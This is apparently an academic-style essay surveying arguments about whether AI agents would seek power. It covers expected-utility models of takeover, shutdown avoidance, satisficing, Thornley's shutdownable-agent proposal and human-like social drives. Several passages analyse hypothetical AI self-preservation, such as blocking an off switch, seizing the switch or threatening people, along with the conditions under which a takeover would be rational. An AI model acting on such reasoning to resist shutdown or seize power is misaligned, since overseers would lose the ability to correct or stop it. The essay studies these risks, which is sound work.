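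The example works because Gallow treats being alive after one round as a different outcome from being alive after none, and Sia may want one far more than the other. An agent that cared only about whether it ended up alive would take the safe option half the time. The safe option also ends the game, leaving Sia nothing further to do, whereas Bostrom expects agents to preserve themselves because a surviving agent can keep working toward its goal. Gallow has shown that having more choices and staying alive can conflict, but not how often they do in practice. Outside such games, an agent that survives usually has more choices left than one that doesn't.

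He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If someone asks him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to say either. In the comments on *Instrumental Convergence?*, the 2023 draft of his paper, he explained that when he says Sia has a bias towards a choice, he means only that its probability is above $1/N$ when $N$ choices are available.

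### Whole plans and first steps

One reader of the draft objected that Gallow's models don't include the kind of actions Bostrom had in mind, such as building technology that makes later actions more effective. In an environment with a million steps, any two complete plans might be equally likely to suit a random agent, even though nearly all the best plans begin with "improve technology". The prize game has the same pattern on a small scale.

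Gallow answered that two of the leanings he described conflict in such a case. More plans begin with the power-seeking step, which counts in its favour, but those plans may leave more to chance, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which leaning would be stronger.

Several readers also questioned the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent, since one would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. The two objections are connected. For example, suppose a dial starts at 0 and an agent has two moves. It can turn the dial one notch up or down on each move, finishing at −2, 0 or 2. Or it can build a tool on the first move and use it to turn the dial ten notches on the second, finishing at −10 or 10. Building the tool is best only two times in five if the agent's desires for the five final positions are independent, but it is always best if the agent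 wants the dial as high as possible or as low as possible.

Goals such as making money or curing a disease are more like the second case, because there are many degrees of success and a better tool helps the agent achieve more. Gallow's assumption that desires are independent rules out this kind of goal almost entirely. Independent desires share a weakness with shuffled goals, since both can give nearly identical states wildly different values. Gallow chose this assumption to avoid projecting human desires onto an alien mind. It is a fair way to model complete ignorance, but it doesn't suit a machine that somebody built to do a job.

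### Why Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Tarsney also assumes random goals and expected utility, yet he finds more truth in the instrumental argument. Much of the difference comes from what each counts as an outcome. Tarsney's agents care only about where they end up, so two routes to the same place are equally good. Gallow's agent, Sia, may care about the route too. He calls this a "grand world" decision, in which each outcome includes what she did to bring it about, and he defends it as the realistic choice. If Sia wants above all to calculate the digits of $\pi$, assuming that she wouldn't mind taking time off to disempower humanity settles part of the question in advance.

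Tarsney's travel agency example shows how much this matters. The utilities in the table are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. In the last column, a traveller may value the same city quite differently depending on which agency sends them there.

| Smaller offer | Larger offer | Chance of choosing the larger offer if only the city matters | Chance if the agency matters just as much |
|---|---|---|---|
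| Lisbon | Lisbon or Prague | 75% | 67% |
| An equal chance of Lisbon, Prague and Oslo | The same, with freedom to move 5 percentage points between cities | Almost 100% | About 54% |

In the second row, the extra freedom is usually worth so little that a mild dislike of the agency outweighs it. Tarsney accepts that if agents may have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kinds of action, no goal attracts almost all of them. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent's tastes, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so such agents may still seek power more often than not. Both figures in the last column are above 50%, as he would expect.

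Gallow's assumption is too strong for most machines, since it lets how an agent acts matter as much as all the consequences. Tarsney's is too strong in the other direction for any machine trained to refuse certain acts. For agents in between, the prediction depends on how much they would gain from power. A slight dislike of grabbing power can stop an agent that would gain little from it, while the prospect of near-absolute power might overcome a much stronger dislike.

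Gallow also tests a stronger claim than Tarsney does. Gallow asks whether instrumental reasoning makes existential catastrophe the "default outcome" (Bostrom's phrase) of building a superintelligent machine, and answers that on its own it does not. Tarsney asks only whether there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Both describe what they find as a grain or grains of truth.

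### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad adds a third claim to Gallow's two, because an agent might pursue power without pursuing very much of it.

| Thorstad's name for the claim | What it says | The same claim about people and money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations | Money is useful to most people |
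| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things | Most people work for a wage |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would take over the world for it |

Thorstad observes that most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, but also because most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. An argument that advanced AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI would seek permanent control over humanity, or something close to it. He complains that defenders of this argument usually give evidence that AI would sometimes pursue resources such as money.

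He explains that the first claim doesn't lead to the second because agents have several goals. Money would help with many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He may bend these scruples now and then, but he won't abandon them for a large gain.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same reasoning to self-preservation. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them against each other. He adds that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals, such as beating human champions at chess, which a machine can't do if no human champions are left.

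### Do several goals make an agent hold back?

Having several goals is no protection unless at least one of them opposes the crime. An agent that wants paperclips and also wants staples has two goals and two reasons to rob the bank. Thorstad's scruples restrain him because of what they are about and how much weight he gives them. Suppose power would increase an agent's success at some task by $G$, to which it gives weight $w$, and would do harm $H$ to people, to which it gives weight $v$. It holds back as long as

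$$vH > wG$$

Thorstad names the two ways this can fail. In "catastrophic underweighting", $v$ is far too small, so the agent hardly minds if people lose control of their future. In "rapid swamping", the agent does mind, but it values its task so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs the harm. An agent could care a reasonable amount about the harm and still be dangerous if $G$ can grow without limit while that concern stays the same.

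Thorstad doubts that ordinary flaws in training would produce either failure. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would be very unlikely to enslave anyone. He also argues that today's systems understand the limits people leave unspoken. Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that instruction, then asked whether it would consider the same plan. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons.

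That answer is good evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weaker evidence about $v$, because the model gave up nothing by turning down an imaginary plan. Thorstad's more secure conclusion is that anyone who predicts catastrophe still has to explain why training would produce such lopsided weights. The usefulness of power doesn't explain this.

### Do the costs fall as ability rises?

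One reply to both philosophers is that they are generalizing from people, for whom power is hard to get. Gallow would have to give up years of his life to become a billionaire, but a superintelligent machine might do it in an afternoon, so it would have less reason not to.

Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the claim that power would cost Sia little is a claim about her desires. Anyone who accepts that an intelligent agent could want anything should be wary of making that claim without evidence of what she wants.

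He is half right. How bad an attempt is for an agent depends on how much the agent gives up and how much it minds giving that up. Greater ability can't change how much it minds, but it can reduce the time and energy an attempt takes and the risk that the attempt fails. However much Sia minds being away from her digits of $\pi$, one hour away is usually better than a thousand. The answer works best for acts that an agent objects to in themselves, since being good at theft, for example, doesn't make theft more acceptable to an honest agent.

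A fuller version of the calculation comes from Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He lists five things that decide whether an attempt to take over the world would be rational for an AI system: how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful plan ($B$), how much it would value the result of a successful takeover ($S$), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way ($I$), how likely it is to succeed ($p$), and how it regards failure ($F$). In a simple form, takeover is rational if

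$$p(S-I)+(1-p)F>B$$

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the peaceful plan is worth 0.7. If the system's dislike of the acts a takeover requires lowers the value of success by only 0.1, it will prefer a takeover when the chance of success is above about 78%. A more capable system might have that chance. But if the dislike lowers the value by 0.4, a successful takeover is worth only 0.6, and the system will prefer the peaceful plan even if a takeover is certain to succeed.

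A more capable system could still get around the dislike by finding other routes. If it objects to lying or killing, it may find a way to take over that doesn't count as either by its own definition. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk depends on assuming a machine so powerful that it can take over very easily, by many paths, with almost no chance of failure. In that case $p$ is close to 1, the machine can choose a path it doesn't mind, and even a tiny advantage over the peaceful plan is enough. If takeover is harder or there are fewer paths, all five quantities matter, and the outcome is much less clear.

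Even an easy takeover can require the agent to give up something else it wants. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but it would require a month of hacking and construction away from home. They will probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. A powerful enough agent could conquer the world without leaving the family, but Carlsmith points out that the argument then has to assume greater powers.

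Another difficulty for the reply is that the peaceful plan may improve too. Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, argues that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over compromise can shrink. An AI system could sell its services and lawfully buy a huge number of paperclips, without risking a war against people and other AI systems. Suppose that compromise would give it 95% of what it wants, while conquest would give it 90%, because fighting would use up the other 10%. It would then prefer compromise. If fighting later used up only 2%, conquest would give it 98% and become the better plan, unless compromise had by then improved to 99%.

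The system might get more from compromise because it is good at its work, which would be welcome. It might also get more because everyone knows what it could take by force and offers it generous terms. In that case, people could lose a great deal of control to an agent that never attacked them. Barnett says his argument is about violent or unlawful takeover and doesn't cover people handing over control peacefully.

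### Would a modest chance be enough?

The other main reply is that a catastrophe can be worth preventing even if it is unlikely. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI agent "would be more than enough to worry about".

The reply has some force against Thorstad, because his third claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power, and one sufficiently capable agent would be enough to create the danger. If a hundred companies each built a system with an independent 1% chance of having goals that led it to seek that much power, the chance that at least one system had such goals would be about 63%. Systems built from similar data and methods won't be independent, so the real figure could be much closer to 1%, but if one system had those goals, many others probably would too.

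It is harder to say where the 1% comes from. One of Gallow's own results gives a minimum probability, but it depends on how finely we divide Sia's options, even if the machine itself stays the same. He proves that if Sia has random desires and $n$ acts to choose from, her chance of choosing any particular one is at least $1/2^{n-1}$. If her options are to carry on working, ask for help, shut down or disempower humanity, the chance of the last is at least one in eight. If we divide "carry on working" into seven different ways of working, there are ten acts, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 in 512.

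We therefore can't use random desires to estimate, even roughly, how worried to be. Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument is fair to anyone who says that catastrophe is the default outcome. It is less fair to someone who says only that nobody has ruled catastrophe out, since gaps in the case for it don't show that its probability is small. But that person still needs some evidence about what real systems want and what they would give up to get it.

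## Which goals give little or no reason to seek power?

If we know roughly what a system's goal is, we don't have to guess from randomly chosen goals whether power would help it. A program whose goal is to earn as much money as possible can always use more computers, customers and cash, but one whose goal is to deliver a single quart of milk has little use for anything beyond a van. The table sorts goals by how much extra power would help achieve them. A satiable goal can be met fully or almost fully with limited resources.

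| Kind of goal | Example | What more power would add |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Earn as much money as possible | Always something, because there is always more to earn |
| Satiable | Make 32 paperclips | A better chance of success, until success is certain |
| Urgent | Bring a quart of milk as soon as possible | Only what the agent can gain and use in less time than it saves |
| Ending in the agent's own shutdown | Switch off for good | Nothing, unless someone else controls the switch |
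| About how the agent acts | Never tell a lie | Usually nothing, because the agent can already comply |
| Aversion to power | Have as little control over people as possible | Something the agent dislikes |

Many agents will have a mixture of these goals. A delivery robot might aim to bring the milk soon, avoid running anyone over, and then switch itself off.

### When is power worth the risk?

Suppose an agent can try its task now and succeed with probability $p$. Or it can first seek power, say by breaking into a data centre. It gets away with the break-in with probability $q$, and then succeeds at the task with probability $r$. If people catch it, they switch it off and the task fails. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth nothing, so the break-in pays only if

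$$qr>p$$

which means that $q$ must be greater than $p/r$. With an open-ended goal, power may also make success worth $M$ times as much, and the condition becomes $qrM>p$.

The last column of the next table shows the longest time the agent could spend gaining power before the delay cancelled the benefit, assuming that success loses 5% of its value with each day of waiting and that the break-in is certain to work.

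| Situation | $p$ | $r$ | $M$ | $q$ must exceed | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited task, almost sure to succeed | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.99 | 5 hours |
| Limited task, likely to fail | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.22 | 29 days |
| Open-ended goal | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 270 days |

Since $r$ is at most 1, an agent with a limited task never accepts a greater risk of ruin than the risk of failure it already faces. If it is 99% sure of success, it won't run a 1% risk of capture. It may still borrow a spare battery, because that is unlikely to get it switched off.

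Curing one patient's rare cancer is also a limited task, but a hard one. If power would raise the chance of a cure from 20% to 90%, the agent would accept up to a 78% risk of ruin to get that power. A limited goal discourages risky bids for power only when the agent can probably achieve it by ordinary means.

The open-ended agent will attempt the break-in even if its chance of success is only about one in a million, but only because it values a million times as much money a million times as highly. Suppose instead that it values each tenfold increase in money equally, and that it would earn \$10 without power, \$10 million with it, and end up with \$1 if it failed. The \$10 million is then worth seven times as much to it as the \$10, so it needs at least a 14% chance of getting away with the break-in. The agent is now far more cautious, even though its goal still has no upper limit.

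Urgency can reduce an agent's reason to seek power because power takes time to acquire. If Gallow's milk-fetching agent stopped to develop better technology, its owner would just wait longer. But an urgent goal can favour power that is quick to get, such as control of the traffic lights for a courier. A deadline also gives less protection as agents get faster. A program may be able to take over a company's computers in an hour, which is too short for a person.

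### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom doubted that giving AI systems limited goals instead of open-ended ones would be enough to keep them from seeking power. He imagined an AI system with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a small chance that one is faulty, so it checks them repeatedly. It keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

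Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, replied that only extreme pressure to optimise could make such a harmless goal dangerous. He argued that nobody needs a paperclip maker that checks its work over and over, or would make money by building one. Making success very slightly more certain would not come close to justifying using up a star.

The break-even calculation favours Crawford while the paperclips are still unmade, because the agent could lose them in a failed bid for power. After delivery, it may have nothing to lose. Let $f$ be the chance that the customer has 32 good paperclips after a failed bid. Seeking power now pays if

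$$q>\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of the paperclips and could become 99.9999% sure by taking power. If people would scrap the paperclips after a failed bid for power, $f$ is 0 and $q$ must exceed 0.999. If they would leave the paperclips alone, $f$ equals $p$ and any chance of success is enough. LeCun thought a coffee robot's reason to protect itself would end when it delivered the coffee. But if the robot still had some doubt about the delivery and cared about nothing else, having delivered the coffee could make a bid for power more attractive.

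A very small cost would change this. If the paperclips are worth \$10, removing the last 0.1% of doubt is worth at most one cent, so an agent that counts the price of electricity will soon stop checking. Crawford is right that a sensible business would want its machine to behave this way, but the machine will do so only if its own goal takes the cost into account. Crawford also says a realistic paperclip factory would try to make a profit and avoid flooding the market. That would limit the number of paperclips, but an agent that wants as much profit as possible still has an open-ended goal.

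A goal can also sound modest but have no time limit. Crawford cites an example from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, in which a machine wants only to hold down one button. It builds fortresses around the button and stores energy to maintain them, because it wants the button to stay pressed for as long as possible. If its goal were to hold the button down only until six o'clock, a fortress that took until seven to build would not help.

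*What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, a reply to Crawford on the forum LessWrong, objects that the pressure to optimise comes from the AI system itself, so its makers can't just decline to apply it. The reply adds that nobody has a good method for shaping an AI system's motives precisely, so engineers who aim for a limited goal may get something else. The second objection is the more serious problem for Crawford's view. The arithmetic shows that a limited goal with a small penalty attached is fairly safe when the task is easy, but it can't show that training will produce such a goal.

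### Settling for good enough

Another idea is to change how the agent chooses. An agent that looks for the best plan may go to absurd lengths for a tiny improvement. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. It could have an open-ended goal, such as making paperclips, and still accept any plan that yields at least 100.

Turner argued that this doesn't remove the tendency towards power. He considered a satisficer that picks at random among all the plans that are good enough. In the earlier Pac-Man example, the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to death, a cherry and an apple in six possible orders. If 5 is good enough, death qualifies in four of those orders. One other ending also qualifies each time, so the agent chooses death half the time in those cases. Overall, it chooses death a third of the time, as often as an agent that always chooses the best ending.

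The same thing can happen with a particular goal. Suppose an agent wants to make at least 100 paperclips and picks at random from 100 plans that would all succeed. One plan uses a rented workshop, and the other 99 begin with seizing a factory but differ in what the agent does with it. The agent will then seize a factory 99% of the time, even though it doesn't need one.

This depends on the agent drawing from a list of complete plans. Turner pointed out that an agent that picks its moves at random behaves quite differently. In Pac-Man it bangs into walls until a ghost eats it, because reaching most of the later endings takes a long series of good moves. A satisficer would probably rent the workshop if it tried simple plans first and stopped at the first acceptable one, or if it picked the cheapest acceptable plan. Turner suggested building in a bias like this, for instance by training a system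 to imitate people, since people rarely seize factories. But an imitator may be unable to do much that people can't.

Crawford also discusses Arbital's worry that an easily satisfied agent might build a helper that is harder to satisfy, much as the lazy sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and it floods the house. Crawford dismisses this as speculation piled on speculation. Still, a rule that accepts any plan with good enough results would allow the agent to build such a helper, unless the helper's side effects count against the plan.

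### Goals about the agent itself

An agent that wants never to tell a lie can achieve this without money or influence. Power usually wouldn't help, because the goal is about the agent's own conduct. If the agent instead wanted there to be as few lies in the world as possible, it could use a great deal of money and influence, along with control over what everyone else says.

A goal about conduct can easily become a goal about outcomes. Carlsmith describes an AI system that wants to act in whatever way an imaginary judge would approve of. The approval is hypothetical, so the system has nothing in the world to control. But if the judge would tell it to cure a disease, the system has an outcome to pursue, and power may help. By contrast, an agent that wants approval from real people has a stake in what they think.

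A goal that ends in shutdown can also remove the reason for self-preservation. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an earlier model in which every situation has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. The best policy is to shut down at once, which makes the agent fairly safe but means it does no work.

Some researchers have suggested giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and having it do useful work to achieve this. Someone else must control the switch, or the agent would shut itself down without doing the work. But that gives the agent a reason to seek power, because it could try to seize the switch or threaten people until they used it. If it also wants to ensure that nobody ever switches it back on, its goal has no time limit.

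An outright aversion to power seems to offer the most direct protection, but only if the agent is averse to the right thing. An agent that hates having power itself might build another machine to hold it, while one that hates concentrated power anywhere might want enough of its own to break up everyone else's. Carlsmith also points out that an AI system that runs a company can't be averse to every kind of power, since its job involves spending money and giving instructions. It would have to be averse only to the kinds nobody meant it to have.

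The aversion to power needn't be absolute. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which often seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. In the break-even calculation, if a dislike of power lowers the value of success after a break-in by a tenth, the agent with the 99% chance won't break in even if it is certain to get away with it, since 0.9 is less than 0.99. The agent with a 20% chance still will if $q$ is above about 0.25.

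### Carlsmith's conditions

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith listed the conditions that must hold before an AI system would seek power in ways its makers didn't intend, up to and including a takeover. Some concern the agent, others concern its motives, and the last also depends on its opportunities.

| Condition | What the calculation looks like without it |
|---|---|
| The system can make plans and compare them | Nothing compares $qr$ with $p$ |
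| Planning drives what it does | The comparison has no effect on its behaviour |
| It carries its plans through | $q$ is low, because the system abandons the attempt |
| It considers bids for power | Only ordinary plans are on the list |
| It cares about some outcome in the world | Power has no outcome to improve |
| It cares far enough into the future | Its concern ends before it can gain power and use it |
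| The bid for power beats its best alternative | $qr$ is no greater than $p$, or a dislike tips the balance |

The condition that an agent can carry its plans through can matter a lot. If a takeover needs 20 steps and the agent has a 90% chance of staying on course at each one, it will complete the plan only about 12% of the time. That is too low even for the agent that has only a 20% chance of succeeding at its task without a takeover.

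Carlsmith distinguishes being able to plan from acting on a plan. A language model may write a decent business plan when someone asks for one, without having chosen its words for their effect on the world. He also gives two reasons why a system might never consider a bid for power. The system may be one that would reject the plan anyway, as most employees would reject embezzlement if they thought of it. Or it may have overlooked a plan it would like, as a sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour. Relying on a very intelligent system to keep overlooking such a plan would be unwise.

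His example for the final condition is an employee who could try to steal \$10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose a successful theft is worth 1 to her, getting caught is worth 0 and her present life is worth 0.6. Attempting the theft has an expected value of only 0.5, so she stays honest. Better security would lower her chance of success, a pay rise would make her present life more attractive, and a hatred of lying and stealing would make a successful theft worth less to her.

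Carlsmith calls changes to what an agent can do "option control" and changes to what it wants "motivation control". He thinks people discussing AI safety focus too much on perfecting one or the other, whereas societies prevent crime with both locks and moral education. The calculation supports his view, since moderate changes to several quantities can together make a bid for power unattractive. Combining the two kinds of control protects less well against a system that can take over easily and in many ways.

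Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of the conditions about agency and motives, because customers want assistants that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business. He is less sure about the time horizon. Many useful tasks are short, and few customers need a machine that cares about the whole future. But helping a company grow over five years leaves plenty of time to gain and use power, and training might produce longer-term concerns by accident. He also thinks AI systems that don't meet the conditions could do a lot of valuable work, such as checking code for hidden flaws.

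### Agents that don't mind when they stop

In the break-even calculation, shutdown is a form of failure, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to remove that reason while leaving the agent's other goals in place. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he accepts that engineers should try to build agents that do what people want, or that are at least reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He worries that both attempts could fail, partly because human preferences determine what counts as resistance. For example, an agent resists if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. So he looks for a simpler condition that would be easier to train.

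Ordinary indifference isn't enough, because a slight improvement to one option ends it. If an agent is indifferent between a short life with 10 paperclips and a long life with 12, adding one more paperclip to the long life makes it prefer to stay on. Thornley wants a lack of preference that survives such changes, and compares it to choosing ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefer the mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agent similarly lacks a preference between lives of different lengths, but no improvement to either, however large, gives it one. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent.

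In practice, most actions leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent act as if it couldn't affect those chances. When two options $X$ and $Y$ allow the same possible lengths of life, it chooses $X$ whenever

$$\sum_l u(X\mid l)>\sum_l u(Y\mid l)$$

Here $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent's life has length $l$. The formula doesn't include the probability of each length.

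Suppose an agent wants paperclips, its life will be either short or long, and its utility is the number of paperclips it makes.

| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips | Sum for Thornley's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the off switch alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 | 110 |
| Block the off switch | 9 | 99 | 90% | 90 | 108 |
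| Seize a factory | 12 | 1,000 | 1% | 22 | 1,012 |

If only the first two options are available, an agent that maximises expected paperclips blocks the switch. Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because blocking it uses time worth one paperclip and brings no benefit that this agent counts. If blocking the switch took no time or effort, the formula would give the agent no reason to block it or to leave it alone.

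Thornley's proposal removes a reason for self-preservation but not the reason to acquire resources. Seizing the factory will almost certainly make people switch the agent off early, which is enough to deter the ordinary agent. Thornley's agent ignores that risk and seizes the factory. It won't use any resources to stop people from switching it off, but they still have to notice what it is doing and act in time.

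Thorstad compares an agent of this kind to a man deciding whether to pay his taxes. The man reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money, so he shouldn't pay. He forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

Another worry is that such an agent would change its own preferences. An agent that doesn't mind swapping mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, can end up with something worse than it started with. It might prevent this by forming a preference between pistachio and mint or, in the case that matters here, between long and short lives. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but Thornley only needs agents to be able to do it and engineers to be able to train them to.

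In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train agents to satisfy POST. The agent goes through the same small world many times without remembering its previous runs, and earns less for choosing a length of life it has often chosen before. In one version with two possible lengths, an agent that chose the same length on its first two runs gets 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again on the third, and 1.11 times for switching. Since it can't remember what it chose, it does best by choosing at random. Whichever length it chooses, it still earns more by doing the task well.

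*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the early test, which used simple agents in a single grid, to neural networks and a language model. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. A usefulness score measured the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its run, and a neutrality score measured how evenly it divided its choices between run lengths. In grids they hadn't seen before, networks trained with either of two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 on both measures, where 1 is perfect. The language model, which chose from written options, scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. The method therefore works outside the exact cases used in training, but none of these tests gave an agent a serious opportunity to gain power.

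Thorstad objects that the usefulness score doesn't reflect lost coins. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that always presses the button collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. The loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins would be a more natural measure, but an agent that always chose the longer run would have the preference they want to remove.

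Thorstad would rather have an agent whose preferences depend on what people ask. His dog wants to eat disgusting things on walks, but drops them when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to continue working until someone asks it to stop, and could treat the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. This would avoid the loss of coins, but it requires an agent that cares what people want, and Thornley designed his proposal for cases where training has failed to produce one.

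## Would human-like motives make an AI seek power, more, or less?

Human-like social motives could make an AI system seek power more or less, depending on the motive. A wish for status or dominance can make power over others a final goal, so a system with that wish would seek power even where it served no other purpose. A wish for approval, or concern for other people, can lead an agent to turn down power it could have used. A dog that drops something disgusting because its owner objects is responding to someone else's feelings, which a simple paperclip maker has no motive to do. LeCun and Heylighen are reassured by the thought that machines lack a wish for status or dominance, but machines that lack a wish for approval or concern for others could be more dangerous as a result.

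### The wish to be liked

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects future AI systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly by default. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he tries to explain why most people don't treat their neighbours as obstacles or raw material, even though people also have goals and plan ahead.

Byrnes explains this with a drive he calls approval reward. He thinks of the brain as a learning system with a built-in reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He argues that this function also makes it feel good when someone whose attention we have seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. The same happens when we are alone and only imagine what a friend or a hero would think, which Byrnes suspects we do thousands of times a day. He attributes the drive to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but neuroscientists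 haven't yet identified them, so the biological part of the theory is a conjecture.

Approval reward matters for power-seeking because it affects which plans people begin. Saving for three months to buy a car is uncomfortable, but Byrnes thinks the saver usually gets an immediate reward too, namely pride in the plan and the pleasure of telling friends about it. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a final payoff worth 100, and each step also brings real or imagined approval worth 15, so the whole plan is worth 250. If each step instead brings disapproval worth −15, the plan is worth −50, and most people would drop it although the final payoff hasn't changed.

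Approval reward also weakens one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, preserving one's current goals. An agent that wants only to cure cancer has reason to make sure it keeps wanting that. People are often content for their values to change, and Byrnes thinks this is because the desires they endorse are roughly the ones that would impress the people they admire. If those people admire open-mindedness, there is little reason to guard one's present goals. But he says approval reward can also make people want to meet and impress somebody in the future, which gives them the usual reasons to stay alive, keep their goals and gather resources.

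Byrnes argues that engineers can't produce this drive just by rewarding good behaviour. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule, he expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, which would still allow it to break them in private. The human reward function has access to a person's thoughts, so people can feel ashamed of a plan they have told nobody about. Nearly all reward functions in AI research, however, respond only to what the system does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes still says that nobody has worked out what code would lead to good social motives.

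### Caesar and the sociopath

If approval reward keeps most people from seizing power, those who do seize it should have less approval reward. Byrnes thinks sociopaths fit this pattern. He mentions a former boss he considers a high-functioning sociopath, who became head of research at a major American university and has held powerful government posts. When a reader asked why sociopaths would want status, Byrnes answered that people pursue prestige mainly because of approval reward, but pursue dominance mainly because of a different drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths. Sociopaths may also want prestige as a means to something else.

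A strong wish for approval can favour seizing power when the people whose approval someone wants would support it. In his history of the civil war that began when he marched on Rome in 49 BC, Julius Caesar reports telling his rival Pompey that his standing had always mattered more to him than his life. He expected his enemies to humiliate him if he gave up his command, and his soldiers and supporters to honour him for fighting.

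Byrnes's theory can explain why Caesar sought power, because approval reward can lead people to want whatever their friends and idols value. But this makes the theory harder to test, since the same drive can explain why one person declines power and another takes it. Testing it would require knowing in advance whose approval each person wanted.

The same flexibility affects what happens after somebody takes power. Byrnes estimates that up to about 99% of people will take pride in following any given norm and punish those who break it. He uses this to explain how societies keep most judges and police officers honest. But this tendency could also help a dictator, who needs officials who take pride in loyalty and informers who enjoy exposing the disloyal.

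A stronger drive for approval wouldn't necessarily make an agent safer. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes speculates that narcissistic personality disorder comes from an unusually strong reaction to other people's attention, which strengthens all the effects of approval reward. His *Social drives 1* (2025) also traces sympathy and the drive for approval to the same brain circuit as pleasure in an enemy's suffering, so an AI system with a full set of human social drives might be kind to the people it served and vindictive towards anyone it saw as their enemy.

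A clever agent might also choose whose approval it cares about. One reader of Byrnes's essay reported replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. That is a single anecdote, but an AI system that could edit its own mind might do the same much more thoroughly. Byrnes says he is strongly concerned that approval reward won't work in very capable AI systems, although he knows of no proof that it can't.

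### Characters learned from text

Language models might acquire something like approval reward without anyone programming it, because they learn from people who have it. Anthropic compares a language model to an actor or author who can produce a vast range of characters. The model learns these characters in pre-training, by predicting enormous amounts of text by and about people. In post-training, the company develops one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* holds that post-training refines the assistant without fundamentally changing its human-like nature.

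If that is right, a model's attitude to power depends partly on which character it has taken on. The characters in human writing include tyrants and usurpers, but also civil servants, nurses and people who resign on principle.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), uses this picture to argue against deriving power-seeking from general principles. In the usual argument, as he describes it, a company trains a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the model learns either to seek power in general or to reason about each task in a way that leads to power-seeking. The model then treats the real world as one more task.

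Amodei objects that this assumes a model that has a single narrow goal and works out everything else from it. His company's researchers have found models to be far more complicated psychologically, with many human-like motives left over from pre-training. Post-training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. Similarly, an accountant learns accepted methods for balancing the books and doesn't have to consider every act that would make them balance. Amodei adds that predictions about how training will generalize across millions of environments have repeatedly turned out wrong.

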